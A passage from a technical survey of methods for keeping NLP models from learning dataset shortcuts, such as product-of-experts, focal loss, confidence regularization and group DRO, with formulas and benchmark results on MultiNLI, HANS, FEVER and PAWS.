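Dependent violates the independence assumption, which makes the product over-correct. In examples ending in "1", the first token is useless, but the bias-only model is just as confident. The main model has access to the "1", so during training it lowers its own probability for the label that the first token indicates, which cancels the bias-only model's mistake. At test time the bias-only model is removed, but the main model still uses the cue in reverse. It gives that label an average probability of 22.5%, where a model that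 ignored the token would give 33%.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI by writing the name of a label at the start of each hypothesis. Their bias-only model saw the whole hypothesis, to simulate knowing only that the cue was somewhere in it. When 90% of the training examples had the correct label written in, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy, while DRiFt lost at most about 5. When every example did, both methods did no better than guessing. The bias-only model then predicts every example perfectly, so the main model has no gradient to learn from, and only new data could help.

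### The learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

Clark and colleagues' remedy for Dependent is to let the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The weight g(x) is softplus(w · h), where h is the main model's last hidden layer for the example, w is a learned vector and softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a). Softplus is never negative, so the weight cannot reverse the bias. Setting g = 1 gives the plain product, and setting g = 0 removes the bias-only model's effect. On Dependent, the learned weight was about 0 in examples ending in "1" and averaged 1.91 in the others, and the over-correction disappeared.

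The flexibility creates a new risk. Nothing stops the main model from learning the cue itself and setting g to zero, which is ordinary training again. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on some datasets and added a penalty to the loss:

R = w_H · H(softmax(g(x) · log b))

The entropy H is highest when the probabilities are equal. For b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), H is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.64 at g = 1 and 0.16 at g = 2, so the penalty pushes g up and keeps the bias-only model contributing to the combined prediction.

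The strength of the penalty, w_H, has to be set by hand, whereas the plain product has no such setting. Clark and colleagues chose it by performance on the test set, as earlier work had done, because no suitable development data existed, and they acknowledged this as an important caveat. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 on the artificial cues to 2.0 on a reading comprehension dataset, so a researcher without test data would have little idea where to start.

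The learned weight helped most in answering questions about images. In the VQA-CP dataset, the most common answer to a given type of question differs between training and test data. The plain product raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while the learned-mixin reached 48.7%, and 52.1% with the penalty. Two earlier adversarial methods had reached 41.2% and 42.3%. The weight was high on questions where the typical answer was likely to be right.

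### Results on HANS

For real data, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with the overlap-based bias-only model and tested it on HANS. The table shows averages over eight runs. The last two columns average results across HANS's three heuristics, with one column for pairs the heuristics label correctly and one for pairs they label incorrectly.

| BERT's accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
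|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

The product gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MultiNLI, and the simpler reweighting did slightly better on both. Within HANS, the product gained 45 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 34 on entailed ones, so much of the change comes from answering "not entailed" more often. On the lexical overlap heuristic alone, the product scored 67.5%, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training. The learned-mixin with the penalty gained only 10 points on non-entailed pairs but kept almost all of its accuracy on entailed ones.

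HANS scores are also noisy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The gap of 1.3 points between reweighting and the product therefore means little, but later work also found a gain over ordinary training. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) got 61.1% on HANS with ordinary training, 64.9% with the learned-mixin and 69.2% with the product.

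Utama and colleagues objected that both the product and the learned-mixin lower accuracy on the MultiNLI development set. With a bias-only model that saw only hypotheses, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.5% with the product and to 80.5% with the learned-mixin. They argued that both methods weaken the training signal from every example the bias-only model gets right, so the main model learns less from those examples and may become biased in some other way. Clark and colleagues raised the same problem, and thought the ideal method would make the main model solve those examples without the cue, whereas the product mostly lets it leave them unsolved.

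He and colleagues found that the loss in MultiNLI accuracy depends on both the main model and the bias-only model. With handmade overlap features, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, while its F1 score on non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 for subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 for constituents. F1 combines the share of non-entailed pairs the model finds with how often it is right when it answers "not entailed". The accuracy of Decomposable Attention, an older network that compares words but ignores their order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8% with the same features and to 56.3% with the bias-only model that adds up word vectors. BERT lost only 2.4 points with that bias-only model. Decomposable Attention is close to a bag-of-words model itself, so it has little left to learn once a bag-of-words model has explained the data.

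Deleting every example that the bias-only model gets right reduced accuracy much more than DRiFt did. When the bias-only model used only the hypothesis, deletion lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 71.2%, compared with 89.8% for DRiFt and 90.8% for ordinary training. DRiFt keeps some signal from most of the data.

### Reading comprehension with distractors

In the SQuAD dataset, a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. Models tend to pick an answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding to each passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question and contains a plausible wrong answer. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model scores each sentence by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. A second version leaves out pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never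 repeat the ones in the question.

| F1 score with the filtered bias-only model | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Product | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The F1 score measures how closely the marked words match the correct answer. Without the penalty, the average weight g was 0.13, so the learned-mixin barely used the bias-only model and gained nothing. With the penalty, the average was 5.16. The 9-point gain overstates the benefit, because it relies on a penalty tuned on the test set and a filter designed around how the distractors were written. With the unfiltered version, the gains were 1.9 points for the product of experts and 5.8 for the learned-mixin with the penalty.

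The trade-off was milder when Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training data of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and tested on questions about places. The product of experts raised the share of exact answers from 41.2% to 44.4% without reducing performance on ordinary questions.

### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, merged the two stages by training the bias-only model, a small branch attached to the main model, at the same time as the main model. The branch is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and the main model with cross-entropy on the product of the two models' predictions. The branch's loss does not update any encoder that the two share, because that would train the encoder to represent the spurious cue. The branch is removed after training.

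Adding a claim-only branch raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% on FEVER-Symmetric and from 86.0% to 86.5% on the ordinary FEVER development data. Schuster and colleagues' method of weighting claims had helped less. On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 66.3%, close to Clark and colleagues' result with two-stage training.

The gains were smaller on the hard subsets. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.2% on hard SNLI examples but fell by 0.4 points on the full test set. InferSent's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.7% on the hard subset but fell by 3.9 points on the full test set. By contrast, Belinkov and colleagues' adversary had lowered InferSent's accuracy on the hard subset.

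Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also showed how narrowly the method acts:

| What the bias-only model sees | Hard MultiNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| The hypothesis alone | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Overlap features | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both, as two separate models | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Protecting the model against one cue did not protect it against the other, but multiplying in a bias-only model for each cue gave most of both gains. Results from He and colleagues partly conflict with this. Their BERT improved a great deal on non-entailed HANS pairs when trained with a bias-only model that sees only the hypothesis and so cannot detect overlap. Given how much HANS scores vary between runs, chance may explain some of the difference.

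BERT models trained on SNLI this way also scored 0.2 to 3.8 points higher on 10 of 12 other datasets. The two exceptions were MultiNLI's test sets, which share SNLI's cues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the strength of the bias-only model separately on each dataset's development data.

### Badly calibrated bias-only models

The pushes in the worked example cancel only if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% turn out as predicted. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, showed that the best possible main model under the product satisfies

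p ∝ P(Y | X) / b

where P(Y | X) is the true probability of each label given the whole example. Any error in b therefore passes straight into the main model.

For example, suppose a cue for entailment is right 70% of the time, but the bias-only model gives entailment 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. If nothing else in the example points to a label, the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Dividing these by b and rescaling shows that the main model learns probabilities of about (0.11, 0.44, 0.44), when it should give each label 1/3. It therefore treats the cue as evidence against entailment, much as on Clark and colleagues' Dependent data.

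Xiong and colleagues proved for two labels that once the bias-only model's calibration error passes a threshold, the main model's agreement with the true pattern falls as the error grows. They also proved that debiasing moves the main model away from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer more than its true probability. If the true probability of entailment is 0.85 and the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the main model will choose the other label. An overconfident bias-only model therefore also lowers accuracy on in-distribution test data.

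The commonly used bias-only models were poorly calibrated. The word-overlap model was overconfident, which fits the drop in accuracy on entailed HANS pairs in Clark and colleagues' results. Their training set-up may also have contributed, because it gave entailment the same total weight as the other two labels combined, although only a third of MultiNLI pairs are entailed.

Xiong and colleagues added a calibration step between the two stages. Temperature scaling divides the bias-only model's scores by a single learned number, which changes its confidence but not its top label. Dirichlet calibration learns a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and can also change the top label. The table shows the effect on the product with BERT, averaged over five runs.

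| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Product, no calibration | 82.8 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| Product, temperature scaling | 83.9 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Product, Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 | 70.7 | 87.1 | 65.9 |

With Dirichlet calibration, the loss of accuracy on ordinary data nearly vanished and the gains on the challenge sets grew. The 2.6-point improvement on HANS is within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 3.4 points before calibration), but Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern with DRiFt and with a form of reweighting. The hypothesis-only model for MultiNLI was underconfident instead. Calibrating it lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%, while accuracy on one of the two hard subsets stayed at 79.4%.

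The learned-mixin was the exception on HANS, where Dirichlet calibration lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%. The theory for the plain product does not apply to the learned-mixin, because its weight g(x) already rescales log b for each example, as temperature scaling does for the whole dataset.

### Later uses and a 2026 study

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) took a BERT model fine-tuned in the ordinary way and used the product loss only to choose which weights to set to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. The pruned network did better than the full one on challenge sets and kept at least 95% of the full network's in-distribution performance with up to 70% of the weights removed. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT therefore already contains a less biased subnetwork.

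Researchers have also applied the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and tend to favour long ones. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains a main reward model together with a smaller one, whose noisy input makes it learn length more than meaning, and then discards the smaller one. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, subtracted what surface features predict from finished evaluation scores and found a similar trade-off, in which agreement with the correct labels improved on examples where the surface features mislead but fell on the full data.

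In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (April 2026) returned to SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a pretrained model with 14 million parameters. Accuracy was 89.1%, against 89.3% with ordinary training. The main model agreed with a hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of test examples, down from 49.85% with ordinary training. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, the main model took 3.0 hours to train and the hypothesis-only model took 0.2 hours, which together equal the 3.2 hours for ordinary training. The method therefore adds little or no training time, at least for small models.

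Despite the title, Mathew's method contains no product. It weights each example's loss by

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label and ε is a small constant. The formula does not check whether that label is correct. An example where the cue confidently points to the wrong label gets the same low weight as one where it points to the right label, whereas the true product would raise the pull on it, from 0.67 to 0.90 in the worked example. This discards the most useful evidence against the cue.

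The accuracy of the hypothesis-only model appears as both 57.7% and 45.8%, the curve showing the effect of the exponent is simulated rather than measured, and the example weights do not follow from the formula. On 150 SNLI test examples with negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. The fall in agreement between the main model and the hypothesis-only model is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect main model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right. If the hypothesis-only model's accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with it 45.8% of the time, and the debiased model already agrees with it slightly less often than that.

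## Example reweighting, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization

Product-of-experts training uses the bias-only model's probability for every label. Three simpler objectives use only b_y, its probability for the correct label y. When b_y is high, the spurious cue alone is enough to get the example right. Example reweighting and debiased focal loss then reduce that example's weight in the loss, while confidence regularization keeps its full weight but trains the main model to be less sure of the answer.

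### The formulas

Example reweighting, the baseline in Clark and colleagues' experiments, multiplies the main model's cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, by 1 − b_y:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised that factor to a power γ and called the result debiased focal loss:

L = −(1 − b_y)^γ · log p_y

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training and γ = 1 gives reweighting. Higher values discount biased examples more steeply, and the default was γ = 2. The original focal loss, from 2017, uses the model's own probability in place of b_y, so it focuses training on examples where the model is still unsure, whereas the debiased version focuses on examples where the cue does not predict the correct label.

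Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues introduced, needs a third model. A teacher with the same architecture as the main model first trains in the ordinary way, then gives probabilities t over the labels for each training example. The method raises these to the power 1 − b_y and rescales them to add up to 1:

s_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y)

The main model then learns to match s instead of the true label:

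L = −Σ_k s_k · log p_k

The targets are the teacher's probabilities when b_y is 0 and uniform across labels when b_y is 1. Unlike the learned-mixin's entropy penalty, confidence regularization has no strength setting to tune. But it needs an extra round of training, and Mendelson and Belinkov note in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) that it is hard to train end to end because the teacher must be trained first.

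### One example under each objective

In the earlier entailment example, the bias-only model gives b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Reweighting multiplies the example's loss by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies it by 0.2² = 0.04. If the teacher in confidence regularization gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), raising these probabilities to the power 0.2 gives about 0.98, 0.55 and 0.55, which rescale to (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). Entailment is still the most likely label, but the ratio of its probability to that of each other label falls from 18 to less than 2.

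If the cue is wrong and the correct label is neutral, b_y is 0.1. The reweighting factor is then 0.9 and the focal factor is 0.81. A teacher's probability for neutral falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. The table compares the objectives at the start of training, when the main model gives each label a probability of 1/3. As before, the push is the negative gradient on the correct label's score.

| Objective | Push when the cue is right | Push when the cue is wrong | Probability of entailment learned from the cue alone |
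|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Reweighting | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that the cue is right 80% of the time, that nothing else in the example helps, and that the teacher always gives the correct label a probability of 0.90. A weighted loss trains the model to predict each label in proportion to its frequency times its weight. For reweighting, that product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each other label, which gives entailment a probability of 0.47 after rescaling. The model therefore still learns part of the cue. Focal loss with γ = 2 overcorrects and turns the cue into evidence against entailment. A γ of about 1.4 would cancel this cue, but a cue that is right 60%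 of the time would need about 1.6, so no single value suits every cue.

At the start of training, reweighting and confidence regularization push almost equally hard on the biased example. They differ later because reweighting slows learning but still rewards the model for becoming certain. If the main model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, reweighting pushes the entailment score up slightly (by 0.02), while confidence regularization pushes it down by 0.43 because its target is 0.47.

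### Lost training signal

A biased example usually contains real evidence as well as the cue. If a premise describes a crowd and the hypothesis says nobody is there, a model could learn from the pair how to compare the two sentences. With b_y = 0.8 and γ = 2, it would take 25 such pairs to carry the weight of one full-weight example. Reweighting and focal loss therefore have an effect like shrinking the training set. The examples they discount also resemble most of the in-distribution test data, so in-distribution accuracy tends to fall.

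Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to avoid losing training signal. Every example keeps its full weight, and its target still shows which label the teacher preferred. As evidence that the lost signal matters, they found that most of the accuracy a BERT model lost on MultiNLI when trained with the product of experts came from examples the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the original accuracy, but also the original failures on HANS. The model could also have lost accuracy because it ignored cues that help on in-distribution data, which would happen however much signal it received.

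The main model trains on soft targets instead of the true labels, so it can learn the teacher's mistakes. If a cue leads the teacher to the wrong answer on a training example, b_y is low and the soft target keeps the mistake almost unchanged. Reweighting and focal loss would give that example nearly full weight with its correct label.

### Results for debiased focal loss

With γ = 2, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 7.4 points to 69.3%, which is 3 points above their product of experts and level with Clark and colleagues' reweighting. MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.0%. With γ = 3, HANS accuracy rose to 72.0% and MultiNLI accuracy fell to 82.8%, but they chose this γ on the test set, as Clark and colleagues had done.

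Accuracy on ordinary data fell more in other experiments. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 64.0% on FEVER-Symmetric but fell from 86.0% to 83.1% on the ordinary development data, whereas the product of experts had not reduced development accuracy. InferSent gained 4.1 points on the hard subset of SNLI and lost 10.7 on the full test set.

In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) reran the published code with six random seeds and found a smaller gain on HANS, about 3 points instead of 7. Focal loss reached 66.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 points. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric persisted (65.1% compared with 56.5%), but accuracy on the ordinary FEVER data fell from 85.2% to 80.5%.

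### Results for confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, with five runs per setting. On MultiNLI, confidence regularization using a bias-only model with overlap features raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, about as much as product of experts did. Development accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas product of experts lost 1.6 points on the matched test set. Nearly all of the HANS gain came from the subsequence heuristic (52.7% to 66.5%) and the constituent heuristic (57.9% to 67.2%). Accuracy on lexical overlap rose by less than a point.

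Product of experts still did better than confidence regularization against hypothesis-only cues. On the hard subset of the matched MultiNLI test data, BERT scored 76.8% with ordinary training, 78.3% with confidence regularization and 79.8% with product of experts. On FEVER, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 85.8% to 86.4% on the ordinary data and from 57.9% to 60.5% on FEVER-Symmetric. Product of experts reached 61.7% on the symmetric data but only 83.3% on the ordinary data. Schuster and colleagues' phrase-based weighting matched its symmetric score and lowered accuracy on the ordinary data by only 0.3 points.

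The third task was paraphrase identification, in which a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training data, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), shared words are correlated with the label "duplicate". In the challenge set, PAWS, the pairs share most of their words, but most pairs are not duplicates.

| BERT's accuracy (%) | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
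|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

No method did well on PAWS. Product-of-experts and the learned-mixin gained about 40 points on the non-duplicates and lost more than 25 on the duplicates. Confidence regularization lost little, but the model still misclassified four out of five non-duplicates, and its accuracy on ordinary duplicates fell by 3.4 points.

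Utama and colleagues attributed this to how much of QQP the cue can solve. Word overlap alone gives the right label for almost 80% of the training pairs, and b_y is above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. With two labels and b_y = 0.9, a teacher probability of 0.95 becomes a target of 0.57. Confidence regularization therefore also loses training signal, because for much of the dataset it trains the main model to give nearly even predictions. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data helped. Confidence regularization then reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.6% for ordinary training.

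Part of the improvement on HANS does not depend on the cue. When the main model was trained to match the teacher's unscaled probabilities, HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. When it was trained on the true labels, with each example weighted by the scaled probability of its correct label, accuracy reached 65.3%. Neither variant lowered MultiNLI accuracy, and the full method did better than both.

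Confidence regularization also made BERT better calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the matched MultiNLI data fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points, compared with 7.7 for the product and 9.9 for the learned-mixin. In the pruning experiments of *A Win-win Deal*, Liu and colleagues found that confidence regularization preserved more in-distribution accuracy than reweighting or the product but improved challenge-set results only mildly, the same trade-off that Utama and colleagues saw.

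### Whether the main model used the cue

All of these objectives treat an example as biased if the bias-only model gets it right, but the main model may have reached the same answer another way. Amirkhani and Pilehvar tested this in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) by comparing the two kinds of model on examples from MultiNLI and FEVER. On about a third to a half of the examples that were easy for the bias-only model, the main model based its decision on other parts of the input. They concluded that discounting all the easy examples wastes training data.

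The finding weakens the case for heavily down-weighting biased examples, but BERT's failures on HANS show that the cue still does harm. Product of experts also doesn't need every biased example to have misled the main model, because its pushes towards and away from the cue only have to cancel on average. If training restores full weight to some of the examples where the cue predicts the correct label, the net push is towards the cue again.

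Modarressi and colleagues turned the objection into a method that decides how much debiasing each example needs. For every input token, they compute an attribution score, which is the size of the token's vector multiplied element by element by the gradient of the model's output score. The similarity ρ is the cosine between the main model's attribution scores and the bias-only model's, and it lies between 0 and 1. The loss mixes the product-of-experts loss with ordinary cross-entropy:

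L = ρ* · L_PoE + α · (1 − ρ*) · L_CE, with ρ* = ρ^(p̂_y^β)

Here p̂_y is the combined model's probability for the correct label, and α and β are settings. With ρ = 0.3 and α = β = 1, an example with p̂_y = 0.8 has ρ* = 0.38, so most of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If the cue points to the wrong label and p̂_y is 0.1, ρ* is 0.89 and the product loss makes up most of the loss. The method therefore relaxes debiasing mainly on examples that the bias-only model gets right for apparently different reasons.

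| Accuracy (%), mean of six runs | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts alone | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
| Fixed mixture of the two losses | 83.3 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 65.2 |
| Mixture set by attribution similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

Most of the recovered in-distribution accuracy comes simply from adding a cross-entropy loss. Using attribution similarity instead of a fixed mixture raised accuracy by 1.5 points on HANS and 1.8 on FEVER-Symmetric, but lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.5 and 0.6 points. The FEVER-Symmetric gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 2 points. The first FEVER row for the product is also not directly comparable with the mixtures, because its bias-only model was a small BERT, while both mixtures used a full BERT that read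 only the claims. MultiNLI accuracy was still 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training, so the method reduced the trade-off without removing it.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the bias-only model with annotations marking which examples contain the cue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. For MultiNLI, they made six groups from the three labels and the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

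Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a small group can have a high loss without much effect on the total. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, each group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. When an example from group g comes up, the algorithm multiplies q_g by e^(η·loss), where η is a step size, rescales all the weights, and updates the model with the example's gradient times q_g. A group with a persistently high loss gains weight until its loss comes down. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

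The method needs a group label for every training example but none at test time. Negation labels are easy to get with a word search, but a cue that no simple rule can detect may need human annotation. The method protects only the groups that the researcher defines, so groups based on four negation words do not directly reduce reliance on word overlap.

Group DRO initially failed on MultiNLI. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT until it fitted the training data, accuracy on the worst group was at least 99% in training but only 66.4% in testing, against 65.7% with ordinary training. A model with no training loss left satisfies both objectives, so the choice between them makes no difference. Stopping early fixed this:

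| BERT on MultiNLI with early stopping (%) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

The 11.7-point gain came with a 1.4-point drop in average accuracy. Fixed weights did not work as well. Sampling every group equally often gave 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training in the same comparison. Fixed weights ignore how hard each group is to learn, and equal sampling seemed to overemphasize the rare group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some set of fixed weights always matches the group DRO solution, but they also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have.

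### Group-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is still hard to beat on MultiNLI when group labels are available. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported worst-group accuracy of 66.8% for ordinary training of BERT, 76.0% for group DRO and 76.8% for their own method, SCER. The 0.8-point gap between SCER and group DRO is about the size of the standard deviations. SCER estimates a direction for the cue by comparing the average representations of groups that share a label but differ in the cue. It then adds a penalty to the worst-group loss when the final classifier relies on that direction. SCER's lead was larger on toxicity detection in online comments, at 74.0% against 70.6%.

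Other work reduces the number of group labels needed. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer of a network, on a small set with balanced groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) introduced a method that uses the same number of group labels but sets weights for individual training examples. On average over four datasets, including MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 1.0 point higher than that of deep feature reweighting, and it also beat group DRO, which needs more labels. In the image experiments of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the choice between deleting, repeating and upweighting examples to balance the groups changed worst-group accuracy dramatically but barely affected average accuracy.

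Whether the method helps can depend on the choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several ways of grouping the same data, and both group DRO and resampling improved worst-group accuracy under some groupings and reduced it under others. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that when the cue is very strong in image classification, the validation data contain too few examples without it to choose settings reliably. Their automatic tool for finding groups also struggled with complex features. Early stopping on MultiNLI depends on the same kind of validation data.

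A lower loss on the worst groups does not guarantee better output either. *STaR-DRO* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to produce structured annotations. Standard group DRO lowered the average group loss but reduced the two F1 scores by 2.1 and 1.4 points, while a more stable way of updating the group weights raised both by 1.1 points.

*UNMASK* (August 2026) automatically searches text classifiers for shortcuts. It expresses each shortcut as a logical rule, tests whether the rule affects the model's predictions, and uses the rules to build balanced groups without human annotation. Its experiments cover MultiNLI, HANS and toxicity detection. Because the groups depend on these rules, they don't protect against shortcuts that the search misses.

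## Debiasing when the bias is not known in advance

Most of the objectives described so far require someone to identify the cue in advance. Doing this for each new dataset is slow, and it may depend on details of the annotation procedure that only the dataset's creators know.

When the bias is not known in advance, the usual approach is to train a deliberately weak model on the ordinary task and use its predictions in place of a bias-only model's. The weak model sees the whole example, so nobody has to decide what to show it. The method assumes that a weak model learns spurious cues before it learns the task. If so, the examples it confidently gets right are mostly biased, and those it confidently gets wrong are mostly anti-biased.

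### A test with an artificial cue

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested how quickly BERT learns a spurious cue. They added a number representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training examples. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these, depending on the version of the data, and a wrong label in the rest. During training, they tested BERT on development examples where the number always matched the correct label, and on the same examples where it never did. After BERT had seen a small fraction of the training data, its accuracy was about 100% on the first set and almost 0% on the second.

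A number that stands for the label is about as simple as a cue can be, so the test provides little evidence about subtler cues. It also showed that stopping training early is not enough. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT relied on the number but gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4. When the probabilities are that close to uniform, the product of experts is nearly the same as ordinary training. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a confident model that scored 98% when the numbers matched the labels and 8% when they did not.

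### Four kinds of weak learner

Utama and colleagues used the same recipe on real data. Their weak learner is a full-size BERT trained for three passes over 2,000 random MNLI examples, or four passes over 500 examples from QQP, which is easier. They chose these numbers using only training data, so that the weak learner labeled 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples correctly and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. The weak learner then predicts labels for the rest of the training set, and the main model trains with reweighting, the product of experts or confidence regularization.

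Using a weak learner that detects several cues at once discounts more examples than using a classifier built for one, so the main model loses more training signal. To limit this, Utama and colleagues flatten the weak learner's probabilities by raising them to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescaling them to sum to 1. At a power of 0.8, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.73, 0.14, 0.14). When they let the power fall to 0 on QQP, the main model's results returned to those of ordinary training, so the model can still learn a cue late in training.

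*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of the weak model instead of its training data. TinyBERT, which has 2 layers and about 4 million parameters, is fine-tuned on all of MNLI and then frozen. BERT is then trained on the product of the two models' probabilities. A second version adds a cross-entropy loss on BERT's predictions alone, with a weight of 0.3.

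Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained the two models together. Their weak learner was a modified version of Decomposable Attention, and the loss was

L = L_combined + 0.2 · L_weak

Both terms are cross-entropy losses. The first applies to the product of the two models' predictions and the label frequencies, and the second to the product of the weak learner's predictions and the label frequencies. The second term trains the weak learner to capture whatever simple patterns it can, so that BERT learns the patterns the weak learner cannot represent.

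This loss does not stop BERT from learning the cue too, so Clark and colleagues added a constraint. For every batch, a solver fits a small classifier to each model's outputs separately, so that each predicts the label as well as it can alone. Suppose both models have learned a cue that makes entailment 80% likely. Each then gives entailment a probability of 0.8, and their normalized product gives it 0.97, which is too confident. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one model.

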